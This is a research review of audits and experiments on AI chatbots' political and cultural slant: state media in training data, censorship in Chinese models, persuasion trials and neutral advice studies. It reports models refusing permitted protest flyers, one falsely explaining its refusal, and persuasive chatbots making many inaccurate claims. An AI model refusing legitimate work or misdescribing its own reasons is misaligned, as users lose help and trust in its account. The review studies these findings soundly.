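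Defenders of these audits reasonably reply that researchers can vary the format and average the results. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) used eight versions of each question. For 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the versions produced the same answer or neighbouring ones. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before answering, collecting dozens of answers and using several measures of similarity. Khan and colleagues don't regard such audits as fundamentally invalid either, and suggest that researchers publish their plans in advance so that they can't pick the format with the most striking result.

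The Haslett study meets only some of these standards. Repeating each question 20 times evens out random variation, but it does not correct any bias caused by making the models reply only with a number. However, the lean towards American opinion appeared with two questionnaires, in two languages and across models from many companies, so its direction is more trustworthy than its exact size.

### From questionnaires to advice

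A model's questionnaire answers could be stable and still be a poor guide to the advice it gives. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) concludes that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they express in open conversation. One example is the weak match Song and colleagues found between questionnaire answers and everyday replies. Looking for the cause, they found that models could easily tell which value a questionnaire item was about, but did little better than chance with everyday replies. When they rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent, though the evidence for this was clearer for personality than for values.

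People have a version of this problem too. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of values in Sri Lanka, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important, yet supported it more strongly when the question described a concrete situation. The term may have been unfamiliar to them. Song and colleagues found, however, that people's questionnaire scores did help predict which everyday replies they would identify with.

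Realistic dilemmas are therefore a better test of what a young user will read. Jeripity Venkata asked models for advice and also found an individualist lean on average, although the comparison with local opinion was rough. This result and the open answers in *LLM-GLOBE* suggest that the lean in questionnaires is not due only to their format. They do not justify using a similarity score to predict how a model would advise the Indian student about her degree.

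### Audits that mention age

Very few audits take account of a user's age. Liu, Maturi and colleagues compared the answers of six models, all now several years old, with those of six age groups in the World Values Survey. The models' answers were generally closer to those of younger adults, most clearly in the United States and less so in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

The researchers then told ChatGPT to assume it belonged to a particular age group. In eight of the thirteen subject areas, this brought its answers no closer to those of Americans that age. The youngest group was 18 to 24, so the study doesn't compare ChatGPT's answers with those of anyone under 18. Telling a model to assume an age is also different from telling it its user's age.

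Song and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between questionnaire answers and everyday replies when they told models to answer as someone aged 20 to 39. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting change in the models' values with the way real people of that age differ from others. The similarity was 0.95 on one questionnaire, a close match, but −0.26 in everyday replies. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire alone would wrongly conclude that the models had adapted to the age group.

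Researchers could do better by adapting a recent safety test. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulates a child who asks "why?", mentions what a friend said, and returns to a question after the model has given a cautious answer. It measures whether models remain safe for children, not which cultural values they express. If the questions were dilemmas about family duty or religion, the same method could show what advice a model gives a fifteen-year-old in Hindi, and whether that advice changes when she argues back.

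## Audits of political slant: state media in training data, censorship and developers' choices

Haslett and colleagues compared Chinese and American models using survey questions that left out political regimes, the subject on which governments have most reason to care about a model's answers. A government can influence those answers by filling the web with its own account of events, which developers abroad then collect as training text. It can also order the companies it regulates to restrict what their models say. Companies also make political choices without government involvement. Audits have found signs of all these influences, but they usually can't prove which one produced a particular answer.

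### Official news in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the first route from training text to finished answers in six linked studies, five of them about China. They looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects for publication. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

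In the first study, researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training set drawn from the web with about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted runs of five words in each document, compared the counts using cosine similarity, and treated a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents naming political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official websites would not remove most of this text.

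Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers chose 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave models the first ten words. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. Their training data probably included the official wording, whether from a government site or copied elsewhere.

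Neither result shows that such text changes a model's answers. The third study tested this directly by giving extra training to copies of Llama 2, a small Meta model that had seen little Chinese. Each copy was trained on scripted news, other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers then asked the copies 144 questions about Chinese politics. When questioned in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had made no difference. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction.

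When asked, the original model said China was an autocracy. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while a copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called it autocratic. The copies differed only in their extra training text, so this is causal evidence that official news can change a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models. The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and a model that has seen little Chinese may be easier to shift. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

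### The same question in two languages

The extra training had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese it replied that this depends on how you define democracy.

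The fourth study tested this systematically. The researchers took pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one originally in Chinese and one in English, translated them into the same language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When the researchers used a model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, both higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

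The researchers changed only the language of the question, so language caused the difference, but the comparison doesn't show why. Chinese web pages that don't draw on government scripts may also be more favorable to China than English ones, and developers may train their models to behave differently in different languages. Official text is plausibly part of the explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese pages in the experiment with Llama 2.

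The sixth study went beyond China to cover 37 countries, including Norway, Turkey and Vietnam. Each of the 37 is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked roughly 134 questions per country, both in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between languages, or the English ones were slightly more favourable to the government.

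This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. In some of their languages, official websites may make up much of the available text even without censorship. The same team's smaller test on vaccine schedules suggests that ordinary public health information can also influence models in this way. As Waight and colleagues argue, state control of the media is still the best explanation for all six studies taken together, although the link to commercial models remains an inference. They used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generations and report that three of the studies, including the one on 37 countries, gave similar results with newer models. According to ABC News, they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

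A teenager in Toronto who asks an American chatbot about China in her parents' language could therefore get a more favorable account of its government than her classmates get in English. She would have no reason to suspect this unless she also asked in English.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Chinese law requires companies to keep certain political content out of their models' answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tested whether this affects what users get by asking four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on Chinese social media, and asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations.

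When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when refusals were excluded.

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A wrong answer can, however, be an ordinary error rather than censorship.

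Pan and Xu also considered other explanations. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the training text was not solely responsible, because refusals would then depend mostly on the language of the question. The difference between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions than on the sensitive ones. If Chinese developers simply had less money or different customers, their models should refuse harmless questions more often too.

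ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models, and it was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. Pan and Xu say that their comparison doesn't establish cause, and most of the models date from 2023. Their point about who loses most is relevant to young users, because a pupil who has just come across Liu Xiaobo's name may not recognise a false answer that somebody who already knows about him would.

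### Official phrases in answers about other countries

A test by the Slovak research institute CEIAS suggests that censorship in Chinese models also affects answers about other countries, so it could matter even to a teenager who never asks about China. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the institute asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, on subjects ranging from food to political opposition, and analysed Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi gave one sentence about Australia before moving on to the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development.

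Claude scored each answer from 0 (any mention of China is relevant) to 3 (the answer barely deals with the country and resembles official Chinese rhetoric). In English, about 10% of all the answers scored 2 or 3. Questions about food, geography and education caused no trouble. The problem depended on the topic of the question rather than on whether the country was friendly to China. These are the shares of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics:

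| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Language affected GLM-5's answers so much that a test in English alone would have made it look almost harmless. Qwen shows that a Chinese model doesn't have to behave this way. CEIAS asked each question only once and tested no American or European models, so the results don't show how often other models bring up China without good reason. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions, so people using the models' own apps could see different answers.

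Everyday questions produced much less slant. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, turned 1,200 news stories into general questions that named no people or places, such as how corporate layoffs affect society. GPT-4o then marked answers that contained even mild signs of Chinese propaganda. In simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, it marked 6.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 4.8% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. It marked almost no English answers from either model. It also found anti-American framing in 5.0% of DeepSeek's answers in simplified Chinese and in none of OpenAI's. A teenager using DeepSeek in English for ordinary schoolwork would probably see very little of this slant.

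### Questions about Taiwan

Taiwan is a harder subject to audit because Beijing and Taipei disagree about what a correct answer is. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, gave 17 models ten questions in English and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid a list of phrases associated with Beijing. The score therefore measures agreement with Taiwan's position more than accuracy.

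GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten questions in both languages, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max failed all ten. But the Chinese model MiniMax M2 did better than the French model Mistral Large 3. MiniMax M2 passed five questions in Chinese and six in English, while Mistral Large 3 passed four in Chinese and three in English.

Ko notes that another DeepSeek model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and suggests that its makers may have tuned it to spread propaganda abroad. The evidence for this is thin because the difference comes from just four questions. If chance decided the direction of each, all four would point the same way one time in eight. CEIAS found the opposite pattern in a newer DeepSeek model, with more official framing in Mandarin than in English.

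CEIAS also found that Chinese models' answers on usually harmless subjects changed when the question was about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Qwen inserted official framing into 97.5% of its answers about Taiwan, although it was among the least affected models on other countries.

### American developers' choices

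American companies also influence how their models discuss politics, sometimes by accident. Waight and colleagues mention two cases. xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic, which news reports identified as South Africa's racial politics. Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

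In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for less obvious differences by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They began with a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated the writer's apparent opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, because the researchers don't ask the model for its own opinion.

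The ratings varied with the language the model answered in and the region where its developer was based. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the two groups differed in both language and origin, the comparison shows how two typical users' experiences differ but does not isolate the effect of a company's nationality.

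The American models also differed from one another in English. Google's Gemini described figures associated with equality, minority groups and environmentalism more favourably, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Baidu's and Alibaba's models also differed, with Baidu's more favourable to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues take these differences as a sign that developers' choices matter as well as the available text, though they did not try to identify which choices. However, each model rated its own descriptions, so one that rates generously could appear to describe people more favourably than it does. The models also date from 2024, and companies change their models often.

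*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), an audit by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested whether ten models, eight of them American, would write protest flyers and limericks criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), while the other five have no laws against it or rarely enforce them (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones.

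The averages hide large differences between models, even between two from the same company:

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
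| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The gap between restrictive and permissive places was about as large for the two DeepSeek models as for Google's and Meta's, and smaller than for Anthropic's. A developer's nationality therefore doesn't explain this result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes justified a refusal by saying, falsely, that it never wrote such material about any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable.

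The Board could not determine the cause. The models may have been protecting the user, since the request for a flyer mentioned a protest in the country concerned, which could suggest that the user was there. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. A model that refuses to criticise a government also doesn't necessarily approve of it. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in restrictive countries, it said no, usually citing human rights. Whatever the cause, the refusal has the same effect on a pupil preparing a poster for a school debate.

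### Why origin matters more for politics than for general morals

Chinese models don't always favour China. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) reports a test in which four models rated six world leaders on various policies, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi Jinping, and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. It rated Taiwan and Japan highest among countries and territories. The French model Mistral didn't rate Macron any higher than the other models did.

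However, DeepSeek rated Xi and Vladimir Putin higher than the three Western models did, and it rated Xi more favorably in simplified Chinese than in English. Its origin therefore seems to shift its ratings without reversing them. DeepSeek's own ranking of leaders would not show this shift, but a comparison between models alone could give the impression that DeepSeek puts Xi first.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with the questionnaire audits, in which Chinese models' general moral answers were almost as close to American opinion as American models' answers were. Developers in both countries draw on much of the same text. DeepSeek, for example, has said it used English and Chinese pages from Common Crawl, the web archive behind CulturaX. Chinese censorship concentrates on threats to the state, so it gives developers little reason to change a model's answers about divorce but a strong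 reason to change its answers about Tiananmen Square. Pan and Xu's results fit this explanation, since the difference between Chinese and American models was smaller on less sensitive questions.

The explanation is still partly a guess, because these audits tested different models in different years. A better test would put both kinds of question to the same models in the same languages. If the explanation is right, an Indian student should notice little difference between a Chinese and an American chatbot when she asks whether to leave her engineering degree, but a much larger one when she asks for help with an essay on press freedom.

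### From one model to another

A model's political slant can also spread to other companies' products through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that opinions can pass between models this way, but there is less evidence about censorship. Ko cites a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, which found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its censorship of politically sensitive questions. If this is right, part of the censorship comes from DeepSeek's training, and companies that run the model themselves would avoid only the part that comes from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

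Companies can also build directly on another developer's model. Pan and Xu cite GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that is based on Alibaba's Qwen and has already raised concerns about censorship. Further training could weaken the original model's tendencies, so the only way to know which ones a local chatbot retains is to test the finished product.

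## Experiments with chatbots instructed to persuade

Testing whether a model's slant changes anyone's mind requires an experiment with human participants. In many such experiments, researchers have told a chatbot which position to argue for, usually on a political question. Few teenagers knowingly talk to a chatbot with such instructions, so the results suggest what one conversation can do when a chatbot is instructed to persuade, rather than what ordinary use does.

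### How a persuasion trial works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to one that discusses something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some trials repeat the question weeks or months later. If people who heard the arguments finish at 60 on average and the others finish at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. This means the average rating moved by a tenth of the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

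Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three studies of this kind with adults in the UK. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations of about nine minutes each. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement.

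Conversation seems to persuade people more than a single message does. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them by 3.6 points more than that. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their American studies were smaller.

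### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran trials before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The trials mainly compared the two opposing chatbots with each other, without a neutral conversation. If both were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about half the gap shown here.

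| Country | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | – |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The American gap is probably smaller because voters already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This explanation fits the results of another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs, which most voters had presumably thought about much less. Among 193 people without strong views on the proposal, those who talked to a chatbot that argued for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one that argued against it.

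The same experiment is one of the few to indicate whether persuasion spreads to other questions. The two groups differed by 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general, 5.3 on synthetic drugs and only 2.6 on cannabis, a gap small enough to be chance. They did not differ on whether states or the federal government should decide. The influence spread to related opinions but weakened quickly, which looks more like a change in attitudes than in values.

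### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In their 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions, training and size, and what it knew about the user.

| What changed | Comparison | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training by the developer | GPT-4o of March 2025 and of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Training for persuasion | Open models with and without it | 2.32 |
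| Training for persuasion | Leading commercial models with and without it | 0.63 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | A plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Model size | Ten times more computing in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Tailoring to the individual | No information about the user | 0.43 |

The persuasion training used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on its own.

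Most of these differences seem to depend on how much information the chatbot gives. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's morals worked less well than instructions to give facts.

A later comparison with human experts also suggests that models persuade partly by making many claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about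 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Shorter replies also leave less room for explanation, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims alone is responsible.

Tailoring arguments to the participant had the smallest effect in the table, and none of the tailoring methods tested added more than one point. These included telling the model what the participant thought and why, and training it on data about age, gender and party. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots without personalised arguments did slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an earlier trial, found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the participants, according to a summary by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026). All these experiments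 tested single conversations, so they don't show what a model might do after months of remembering the same user.

### More claims, more errors

Of the 466,769 claims fact-checked in the 707-issue study, 81% were rated accurate. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

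The models seem to make these errors because they produce so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election trials, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Errors may not favour all sides equally. A commentary on the election trials, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warns that gaps in models' knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies", even when the models are told to be truthful.

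Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the comparison with debaters, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as closely associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. A pupil who feels well informed after a chat about a foreign conflict may therefore not know which parts to check.

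### From opinions to actions

People may give a higher rating to please a researcher, or because a rating commits them to nothing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 UK adults to act after the conversation. Participants could sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons or farm animals, by entering their name and email address on another website. In two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral. In the first experiment they also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition, from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

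The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. However, instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signatures the least of the eight tested (16.2 points).

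Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. A chatbot can therefore affect what people do without changing what they think, which makes behaviour alone poor evidence that it has passed on values.

### How long the effects last

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that American states charge their own residents, and the researchers questioned participants again five weeks later.

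| Trial | Delay | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues, GPT-4o only | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American election | Over a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, comparison with human experts | Five to ten months | 14% |

The American election figure is less secure than the others. Lin and colleagues estimated it by comparing each person's change at the follow-up with the same person's change just after the conversation, while allowing for their first rating:

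later rating − first rating = a + b × (rating just after − first rating) + c × first rating

Here b, the share that remains, was 0.34. But the experiment randomized only which chatbot people talked to, not how much their ratings changed, so b could also reflect people who were already changing their minds. Lin and colleagues think this unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart. When they compared the two groups directly, the remaining gap in candidate preference was 26% of the original and not statistically different from zero. The original effect was so small that a direct comparison could easily miss what remained.

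The clearest result comes from the longest follow-up, in September 2026, when 2,782 people from the comparison with human experts rated the same issues again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. One conversation can evidently have a small effect that lasts for months. These trials don't show whether the effects would add up over many such conversations, which a daily chatbot user could have.

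### Moral judgements

Most of these trials concern policies and politicians. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants then talked to a chatbot in Chinese for five minutes. The chatbot argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After four other scenarios, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

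When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either case.

The reported growth rests largely on the effect sizes, which appear to be wrong. When the same people answer twice, researchers often calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. This d also equals t, the statistic that tests the change, divided by the square root of the number of people. The study gives a d of 1.58 for the immediate move towards strictness among 26 people, which would imply a t of about 8 and a p-value far below the reported 0.001. The results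 would be consistent if 1.58 were the standard deviation of the changes instead. The average change was 1.25 points, so d would then be 1.25 / 1.58 ≈ 0.79.

| Measure | Printed d, immediately and after two weeks | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter ratings | 1.58 and 2.27 | 0.79 and 0.65 |
| More lenient ratings | 0.83 and 1.05 | 0.61 and 0.64 |
| Overall persuasion index | 0.18 and 0.41 | 0.49 and 0.31 |

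The recalculated effects are still substantial, but they show no clear growth. (They are not directly comparable with a d between two separate groups.)

The overall index also excludes two participants who scored more than two standard deviations from the average, though chance alone should produce two or three such scores in a group of 53. Without these participants, the two-week result is only just significant (p = 0.043), so it may depend on their exclusion.

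Another problem is that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. The index counts this drift as persuasion after the moral conversations, whereas upward and downward drift cancel out after the neutral ones. Teng and colleagues checked for this by analysing neutral scenarios with high and low first ratings separately. Neither group changed significantly straight after the conversation, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell without any persuasion, which narrowed the gap between them and the ratings the chatbot had argued against.

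The study is good evidence that a chatbot can quickly change how young adults judge a particular act. It is much weaker evidence that a chatbot can change their moral values, because participants judged only a few cases and the chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment they recommended.

### Persuasion for good causes

The same technique can serve aims that most people would welcome. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two trials by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories. In the 2024 trial, chatbot conversations full of facts, much like those that work best on policy questions, reduced people's belief in the theories. In the 2026 trial, chatbots persuaded people to believe them.

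Chen and colleagues based their chatbots' instructions largely on training materials for a kind of doorstep conversation that earlier researchers had used to reduce prejudice against transgender people. In their second experiment, one chatbot argued that transgender people should be able to use the toilets that match the gender they live as. Another chatbot used the same approach to argue against raising the minimum wage.

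An AI can also improve a political conversation without taking a side. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to word their messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed, perhaps because the assistant was not arguing for any position.

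### The ages of the participants

All these trials tested adults. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people aged 18 and over, and the participants in Hong Kong were 23 on average. The best clue about age comes from Poland, where Lin and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted a larger effect. Age was the strongest predictor, and the effect was smaller among older people. In Canada, the strongest predictor was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more were persuaded more.

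These searches were exploratory, and a smaller effect among older Poles doesn't show how large the effect is among those aged 18 to 29. It is even weaker evidence about fifteen-year-olds, who can't vote and may never have thought about the candidates.

### Would people choose these conversations?

The strongest reason to doubt that these results matter outside a study is that the researchers paid people to take part, while a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. According to Nature Asia, the participants in the election trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

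In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds worked about as well as a chatbot conversation, and slightly better on one measure. The researchers then advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms to see how many people would talk to it. An offer of $1 for a conversation reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them wrote at least two messages.

They estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for advertisements. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the twelve experts they consulted, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 for each voter persuaded.

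In another way, the trial may understate what chatbots can do. Its chatbots had instructions to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The models that beat the debaters wrote about 300 words in a single reply, and most of that was information.

The cost of finding an audience also matters much less to a company whose chatbot people already use. Many Australian children have already asked a chatbot about the news without being paid to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these models could gain influence by choosing which positions the models argue for. But such a company would still need users to stay for a long political discussion, and a pupil who wants two sentences for her homework may leave before the chatbot has made many of its claims.

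## Experiments on ordinary use: writing help, advice and neutral conversation

People usually open a chatbot for help with an email, an essay or a decision, and nobody has instructed it to persuade them. Experiments that recreate this situation come closest to testing value transmission. They show that such help can change what adults write, what they think about an issue and, briefly, which values they prioritize. There is much less evidence that these changes last.

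### A conversation that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to give advice on three real dilemmas posted on Reddit, each involving a conflict between personal goals and obligations to other people. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. The other two were about whether to take a better job in another city and whether to move out of a household that depends on the poster's rent and care.

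In each of three rounds, participants read a different dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and then rated 19 of the short portraits that Schwartz's questionnaire uses to measure values. Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to advocate any value, recommend an action or settle the question.

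The main score compares the personal and social halves of Schwartz's circle:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the numbers of portraits for each group of values, and a score of zero means equal weight on both halves. For each chatbot, the researchers took the change in this score since the first round and subtracted the change in the control group.

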